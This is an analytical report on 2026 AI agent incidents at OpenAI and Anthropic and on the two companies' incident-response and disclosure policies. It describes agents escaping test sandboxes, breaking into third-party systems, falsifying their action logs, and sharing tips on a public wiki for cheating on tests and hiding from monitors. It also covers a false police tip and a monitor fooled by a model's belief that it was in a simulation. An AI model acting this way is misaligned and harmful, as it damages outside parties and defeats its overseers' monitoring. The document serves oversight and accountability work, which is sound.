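The review also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not make that check. OpenAI gave the same account in its blog post of 26 August. Its July announcement had labelled its findings preliminary. Despite the error, that announcement was far more useful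 to Hugging Face than a correct one would have been five weeks later.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters to anyone who uses transcripts to decide whether an incident has occurred. About 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers checked contained a successful falsification, always a small one. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer. According to The Next Web, the review found that agents put more effort into evading automated security checks than into avoiding humans.

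The review contains almost nothing on how OpenAI's staff made their decisions. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May observation and the alert of 19 July. The period included 27 June and 5 July, but the review's questions were about what the agents did, and OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's single sentence therefore remains the only official evidence about the decision of 27 June.

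Critics also questioned the review's independence. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to weigh how hard to press them. Krueger wanted dozens of investigators who had no such relationship and who would get as much time and access as they needed.

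METR acknowledges that it relies on good relations with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. These considerations influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

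OpenAI gave the reviewers more access when they asked for it. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. There was too much for the three reviewers to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Hindsight or negligence

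OpenAI's technical report and blog post, both published on 26 August, give different answers to the charge that it ignored warnings. According to the technical report, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that the same signals "should have" done so, which admits a failure and not only that a faster response was possible.

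The defence that the problem is obvious only in hindsight is reasonable for May, when a team saw fragments of behaviour that resembled an everyday training problem. It is weaker for 27 June, because responders had already established that agents were moving through a network they should not have been using. It is weakest for the restart on 7 July. OpenAI knew by then that something had taken administrator control of a system connected to its sandboxes, and it resumed testing within about two days, although it could not have known about the further flaws that the agents would find.

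Outsiders were generally harsher. Forlini concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was clearly inadequate. A critic quoted in The National compared the episode to a chemical spill, after which people would demand accountability rather than marvel at how well the chemical was engineered. Legal negligence would depend on what a careful company would have done, and there was little established practice to compare OpenAI with. Still, OpenAI compares poorly with software operators' rules on declaring incidents early.

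There was also a dispute about severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical", and the company had been treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted Wildeford as saying that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if an escape followed by an attack on another company did not count as Critical. Another expert suggested the threshold might require deeper control of a computer's operating system. It later emerged that agents had gained that kind of control over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, though they did it by adapting an attack on a flaw that was already public.

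The framework ranks models by what they can do, which is different from rating the severity of an incident. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" but has not published a severity level for it or for the incident of 5 July. On 28 July it said it would take the matter to its safety committees under the framework once its review was complete.

### Other websites and a change of label

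OpenAI's July announcement named one victim. A week later, on 28 July, the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face, "which involved a platform-level compromise".

By that standard, much misbehaviour would not count. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), but the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents. The agents had used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding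 from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way to get round the deletions.

Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents could write on it without breaking into anything. A security team looking for a compromised platform would have had little reason to declare an incident, even though the moderators had thousands of unwanted pages to remove.

OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki, so the date of its first signal and the length of its silence are still unknown. Nolan describes two pieces of evidence that it had known for some time. The agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses associated with OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the activity and shut it down. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known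 for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but the employees' claim was broader than that.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

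In its defence, OpenAI said that the wiki episode resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. OpenAI promised to publish a framework within weeks.

OpenAI also changed its description of the original event. It had filed the July announcement under "Security" and called the break-in a "security incident" in the title. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood" the matter primarily as a security issue, because a platform had been compromised. It now attributed the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and treated cybersecurity incidents as one of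 several results of misalignment.

Unlike a security incident, misalignment doesn't require a breach of a system's defences, so the new label also covers an agent that fills a public wiki with messages. OpenAI coined the term "agent spam" for such posts on other people's sites. Using the wider label also means involving people who know how the models behave, and they might have asked on 5 July why the agents had attacked the package store. But models constantly depart from their makers' intentions in training, so a company that called every case an incident would need another way to identify the serious ones.

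The number of known victims grew under the wider label, and by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It was contacting them as it found them, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website.

On 25 September OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but in 53 cases agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI had worked with the sites to remove most of the images and was still removing the rest. It was searching its records backwards from July, one month at a time, and had not yet determined when the first case began.

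## Anthropic's searches of its own records, July to October 2026

OpenAI was still working backwards through its records in late September. Anthropic had started a search of its own on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first announcement, to find out whether Claude had done anything similar. In a retrospective review of this kind, a company goes back through stored transcripts to look for incidents that nobody declared at the time. Anthropic published three reports on what it found:

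| Date | Three break-ins, reported in July | A fourth break-in, reported in September | False police tip, reported in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | April for the earliest | January | 18 July |
| First signal | 23 July | August | 28 September |
| Declaration | 24 July | August | Between 28 September and 7 October |
| Containment | 23 July at the latest | 23 July at the latest | 18 July, by a spam filter |
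| Notification | From 27 July | By 9 September | 7 October |
| Publication | 30 July | 9 September | 9 October |
| Onset to publication | 91–120 days for the earliest | 221–251 days | 83 days |

The ranges are wide because Anthropic gave only the month in which the earlier break-ins occurred. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who had seen warnings and not acted on them, nobody at Anthropic had noticed any warnings, as far as the company has reported. Almost all of the delay there therefore came before the first signal.

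### The search of 23 July

All three July incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret text, called the flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

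According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on a Thursday, found suspicious transcripts the same day, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations before identifying any incident. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular and contacted the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It published its account on Thursday 30 July.

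| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for Python code. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. |
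| Internal research model | 1 | Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. |

Anthropic stopped the tests before investigating, whereas xAI let Grok keep posting for hours while its staff looked for the cause. The choice was easier for Anthropic because pausing a test doesn't inconvenience customers.

By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. PyPI's security software had automatically removed the malicious package, which limited the harm, but nobody learned who had caused it. If Anthropic had not searched its records, quite possibly nobody would ever have connected these events with Claude.

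The earliest of the three had gone undetected for 84 to 113 days. The runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which was also long enough to catch the attacks in progress. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by checking for open internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic's report gives no sign that the company had already planned to look through these transcripts for break-ins, and in it Anthropic commends OpenAI for publishing. This is a practical argument for publishing early. OpenAI's first account was wrong about the models' motive, but Anthropic learned from it what to look for and had its first signal within two days. Anthropic in turn urged other AI companies to review their own tests. Meta has made a similar disclosure.

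### What six runs in 141,006 imply

Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, explains why the company had missed these runs. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it mostly ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

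Suppose a company reviews a random share *f* of the transcripts. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the six runs is:

1 − (1 − f)⁶

Finding all three incidents is much harder. Two of them consisted of a single run each, so both of those runs have to be in the sample, along with at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs:

f² × [1 − (1 − f)⁴]

| Share reviewed | Transcripts | Chance of including any of the six runs | Chance of including all three incidents |
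|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% | 14% |
| 90% | 126,905 | Nearly 100% | 81% |

These figures optimistically assume that a reviewer who reads about a break-in will recognise it. Even then, a company that reviewed one transcript in ten would probably have found nothing and might have concluded that its tests were safe.

A random sample is much more likely to include the condition that made the break-ins possible, a working internet connection, than a break-in itself. Google's engineers recommend looking for this kind of "hazard state". Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had a working connection, but if 1% did, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who looked for open connections could then have raised the alarm before any model attacked anybody. An engineer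 could also test the connection before the run, without any transcripts.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude might have had internet access, and in many of them the connection may have been closed. The rate of one in 23,501 therefore does not measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, the research group that had helped examine OpenAI's agents. The set included a record of a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

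Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes this incident only briefly. The model was unable to abort its task and then broke into other parties' systems. The discovery moved the known start of the incidents back from April to January and brought the total to seven runs. All four incidents came from environments built by the same partner.

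Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and records from training. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
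2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

There were too many transcripts for people to review. Reading those in the second stage alone would have taken about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each, so software made nearly all of the decisions about which ones deserved a person's attention. It first ruled out the 98% of transcripts that showed no sign of involving the internet. Those might have included transcripts of an agent that did damage only inside Anthropic's network.

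The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of all serious incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. At 95% confidence, the result supports only the conclusion that the search catches at least 47% of serious incidents. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic designed the search with these four incidents in mind.

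Anthropic's tests of new monitors also gave a specific reason to doubt Claude as a reviewer. The monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The reviewer in the search of 481 million transcripts did not make the same mistake, since the search found the break-in, but Anthropic already knew about that incident.

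### From operational failure to misalignment

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that Claude had been given a hacking task and false information about its surroundings. When Claude came across real companies, it took them for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic listed this among the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. Another was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used a connection that was already open.

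By 31 August Anthropic had come to attribute the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The report of 9 September, published 41 days after the first, describes those faults in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic called the incidents serious, and more severe than any behaviour of this kind it had previously reported.

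The facts of the three break-ins had hardly changed. The main exception is that the September report describes Opus 4.7 as having downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, while the July report mentioned only access to the data. What changed was Anthropic's method of working out why the models had acted as they did. In July it had relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Over the following weeks it added several tests:

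- **Resampling.** Researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, edited the evidence in front of it, and watched whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed in the simulation, stronger signs of reality should have stopped it. They made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop.
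- **Fresh readings.** The researchers showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.
- **Follow-up questions.** Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions could cause harm. It admitted more when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers.
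- **Interpretability.** Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

The resampling result is the strongest of these because it tests the model's actions and doesn't rely on its statements. Anthropic had praised the internal research model in July for stopping by itself, but when researchers reran that transcript from various points, the model usually went on with the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better on one point. It had recognised that its target was real and assumed it was allowed to attack, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

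Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about its beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to publish quickly. But the July report already contained some of the evidence for a harsher judgement. Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after it recognised a real company. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way out of that concern, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A reader in July could reasonably have called this behaviour misalignment without further experiments.

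Another incident counted against the milder view. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain the behaviour.

The two classifications are compatible, since an event can have more than one cause. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But the classification affects the response, as it did at OpenAI. If the model is at fault as well as the network settings, the company has to ask what the same model might do elsewhere and whether later models share the problem.

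In September, Anthropic ran a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

OpenAI made a similar change that summer, relabeling its case from a security incident to misalignment. Both companies' first reports described most of the events correctly but were unreliable about the causes. Anthropic could have avoided much of the later correction by publishing the events in July and leaving the cause open, much as the AI Incident Database's editors leave intent out of their descriptions.

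Anthropic deserves credit for revising its judgement against its own commercial interest. But it made both judgements itself, and in July no outsider had the transcripts needed to dispute the first.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the murder and had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

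Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company admitting that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, but a person given the same list would have known not to invent evidence in a murder case.

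Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which links to a local news report. The company notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports. It published its account on 9 October.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
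| Tip sent | Anthropic finds it | 72 |
| Anthropic finds it | Police hear of it | 9 |
| Tip sent | Police hear of it | 81 |
| Tip sent | Publication | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It lasted 81 days, closer to three months than the two given in press reports. Detection took 72 of those days, so the complaint is mainly about monitoring. The other nine are harder to explain, because in July Anthropic had begun notifying organisations three days after identifying the incidents. It may have been preparing notices to several agencies at once, but this tip concerned a murder investigation, and Anthropic could have made a short call to the police without waiting for the other cases.

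The police already had a copy of the tip, which officers found in the website's records after Anthropic's call, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. They could not have learned from the record that an AI model had written it. In a statement, the department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

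Neither of Anthropic's earlier searches had found the tip. The July search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, and this was a test of ordinary web tasks, run five days before that search began. The September search included many other evaluations, but either this test was not among them, the search missed the transcript, or the tip was less severe than what Anthropic was looking for. The last explanation is plausible, since the company reported only that it had found nothing as bad as the four break-ins. A search, like a declaration, has a threshold, and whoever sets it decides which events the company will hear about.

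Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

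Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic rates them as far less severe than the break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

That is accurate for the police tip, but only because a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted hours of work or cast suspicion on someone who lived nearby. Because the filter was outside the AI system, the tip would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, but probably only as a hazard under the OECD's definition. A severity rating based on impact also depends on what the company can find out, and the police, who were best placed to judge the impact here, did not know there was anything to assess.

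Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves and supplied the dates of the tip and of Anthropic's notice. Without those dates, outsiders could not have worked out the 81-day gap.

Some of the other cases also involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The administration responded with a reporting requirement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

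### Monitoring added since July

In August, Anthropic built a classifier that checks a model's actions during risky tests. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The task now stops by default, before anyone has to declare an incident. In the test of 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after they had traced the alert. Anthropic has not specified who receives the classifier's alert or what that person may decide.

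The company paused both its own cybersecurity tests and those of outside partners while it made these changes. It also paused some training for several weeks, then added a similar classifier there, modified so that models would not learn to evade it. After-the-fact monitoring now covers most other internal use of its most capable agents. Outside testers that use pre-release models with reduced safeguards have to commit to a set of rules, which include:

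- sealing the environment from the internet by default and checking this before every evaluation;
- confirming that the task can be solved, because a model faced with an impossible task tends to look for a way round it;
- stating which systems the model may touch, as an instruction and not as a claim about the environment;
- running a monitor that knows those limits, ends the test and alerts a person if the model crosses them.

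Under the third rule, a tester would write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Claude had in effect been told the latter, which gave it a reason to treat every real website as fake.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the break-ins it already knew about. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have stopped the three July incidents, and a classifier from Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of them. Like OpenAI's similar estimate, these results have the benefit of hindsight.

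The August classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, because Claude was meant to have internet access in that test and filled in a public form without probing or escaping from anything. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access works even against misbehaviour nobody has anticipated, but the company loses a realistic way to test agents that its customers will use on the real web.

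More alerts will help only if people act on them. In its 31 August post, Anthropic disclosed that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It suspects that such environments, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to the break-ins. If so, someone at Anthropic had seen part of the evidence before July, though in a form that nobody would have recognised as a warning about real companies.

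### METR's investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four break-ins. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have Anthropic's permission to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those of the OpenAI review, which did not cover how staff had made their decisions. METR could ask Anthropic's employees why nobody checked the internet connection for months and who decided that a sample of transcripts was enough.

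*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026), published on 20 October, was separate from the investigation and much more limited. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report from August and did not have the access promised for the investigation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They expect different terms for future work.

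## What AI companies' policies say about who decides

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the people who decided whether to stop or restart the tests behind their 2026 incidents. A published policy could settle in advance who makes such decisions. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, pointed out that the developers write their own rules (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

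The table compares five companies' policies. OpenAI's row includes its announcements up to November 2026. The other rows are older and come mostly from a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at each of the five companies and found none. California's requirement took effect after the survey, so the other four companies may have filled some of these gaps since.

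| Company | What counts as an incident | Severity levels | Who may declare, and who may pause a model | Time limit for telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Defined in an internal plan; public examples only | Promised in August 2026; apparently unpublished | Declare: absent, though any employee may flag a case. Pause: staff who receive a severe alert | 6 or 12 business days for simpler misalignment cases; absent for complex ones |
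| Anthropic | Absent | Absent | Declare: absent. Pause: the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide on training and release | Absent |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | Absent | No one named for incidents | Absent; an aim to tell authorities about some dangerous models |
| Meta | Absent | Absent | No one named for incidents | Absent |
| xAI | Absent | Absent | No one named for incidents | Absent |

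All five companies have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. But these policies are mainly about whether a model's abilities make it too dangerous to develop or release, and a model can cause an incident without being especially capable. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

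### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU rules, sets a lower threshold, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face was far below both thresholds.

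The threshold for declaring an incident is in a third document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is internal. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives only an outline of how it works:

1. A possible incident comes to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity.
2. Staff follow the plan to decide whether it qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell.
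3. Response teams investigate the cause and extent of the incident and contain it if necessary.
4. Staff work out whether any law requires a report and whether to tell anyone else.

The outline does not define an incident, set severity levels, or state who decides whether an incident has occurred and how long they have to decide. The framework is, however, quite specific about changes to its own text. It lists the officers who may propose changes, puts the legal department in charge of the process, and sets a 30-day deadline for publicly recording material changes.

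OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping some of the plan private. A person misusing ChatGPT could stay just below a published threshold, and a model might learn to do the same. But this doesn't justify withholding the job title of whoever makes the decision or the deadline for making it.

The secrecy also makes it hard to learn from failures. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that it already had thresholds for escalation, response leads and on-call rotas. It cited its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of its ability to undo a release quickly. So on-call staff presumably had a plan to consult when they advised on 27 June 2026 that a test need not stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether the plan didn't cover the situation or the staff didn't follow it.

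A company may also fail to apply a rule it has published. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to placing models in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all of which OpenAI released after publishing the framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework* and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objects that the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for loss of control.

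### The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee

One of the two bodies that oversee safety decisions at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. It assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and it oversees the *Preparedness Framework*. It can only make recommendations, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the company last revised the framework.

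The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, supervises OpenAI's practices from outside management. OpenAI presents the committee with material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A spokesperson told Fortune that the committee also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face break-in.

These bodies are suited to decisions that take days or weeks, such as whether to release a model. Neither has a published role in the first hours of an incident, when somebody has to decide whether to switch off a test. They could still approve in advance the rules that on-call staff follow, and check afterwards whether staff followed them.

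Management has shown it can pause work on a large scale. In August 2026 OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had disclosed the break-in four weeks earlier.

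The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told The Next Web that the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). By both accounts, several people share the work of assessing these risks, so the company needs a rule about who takes charge of an event that doesn't fall clearly within one person's subject.

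### The misalignment escalation protocol

OpenAI promised a rule of this kind in its technical report of 26 August. The Hugging Face break-in had shown, it wrote, that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. OpenAI would therefore add a protocol for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

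| Part | What OpenAI promised | What the report left open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based triggers | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each severity level | The number of levels and the response at each |
| Escalation protocol | A process for sorting and passing on whatever a monitor or an employee detects | Who receives an employee's report, and how soon that person must act |
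| Response ownership | A more specific list of the teams that must take part, including security and safety | Which team leads |
| Decision rights | Rules on who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate notices to those affected and approve a restart | The people or roles that hold each right |

The report gives three examples of behaviour that may trigger escalation: trying to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and bypassing another organisation's security. Under these triggers, the OpenAI team that saw an agent using the secret message board in late May would only have had to recognise behaviour on the list, not judge whether it was dangerous or just another case of a model gaming its task.

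OpenAI also promised to set severity thresholds for training. Depending on the behaviour, staff would contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run.

OpenAI is extending the software that checks models' written reasoning, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

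In July, agents continued while responders investigated. Under the new rule, responders would have to justify letting them continue. A pause 30 minutes after the 12:03 UTC alert on 19 July would have come more than two hours before the agents read 956 stored secrets.

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI has not defined a false alert, so a responder who thought the agents were only doing what their hacking test required might have dismissed the alert as false well within 30 minutes. In addition, the alert came from a network monitoring tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only for alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning. To cover such cases, the rule would need to apply to every severe alert and require a pause unless someone confirms that the activity is permitted.

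OpenAI appears not to have published the finished triggers, or the names or roles of those who hold the decision rights, though it has published several related documents and announcements since August. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents, which would cover investigations of misalignment. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into established practice. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

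OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes training models without an internet connection and automatically stopping a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. On 19 July, they took more than five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests. Now that a stop takes so little time to carry out, any long delay will come from deciding to order one.

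### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI published a separate set of rules on when to tell the public about misalignment, after admitting that it had kept quiet about the agents on the German wiki. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

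| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None given |

OpenAI says the framework favours openness when a case's importance is uncertain. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The deadline of six business days is the only published one in the comparison that a company set for itself, and it would be fast by 2026 standards. Anthropic took six days from identifying its three break-ins to publishing them, but most of the other cases took much longer.

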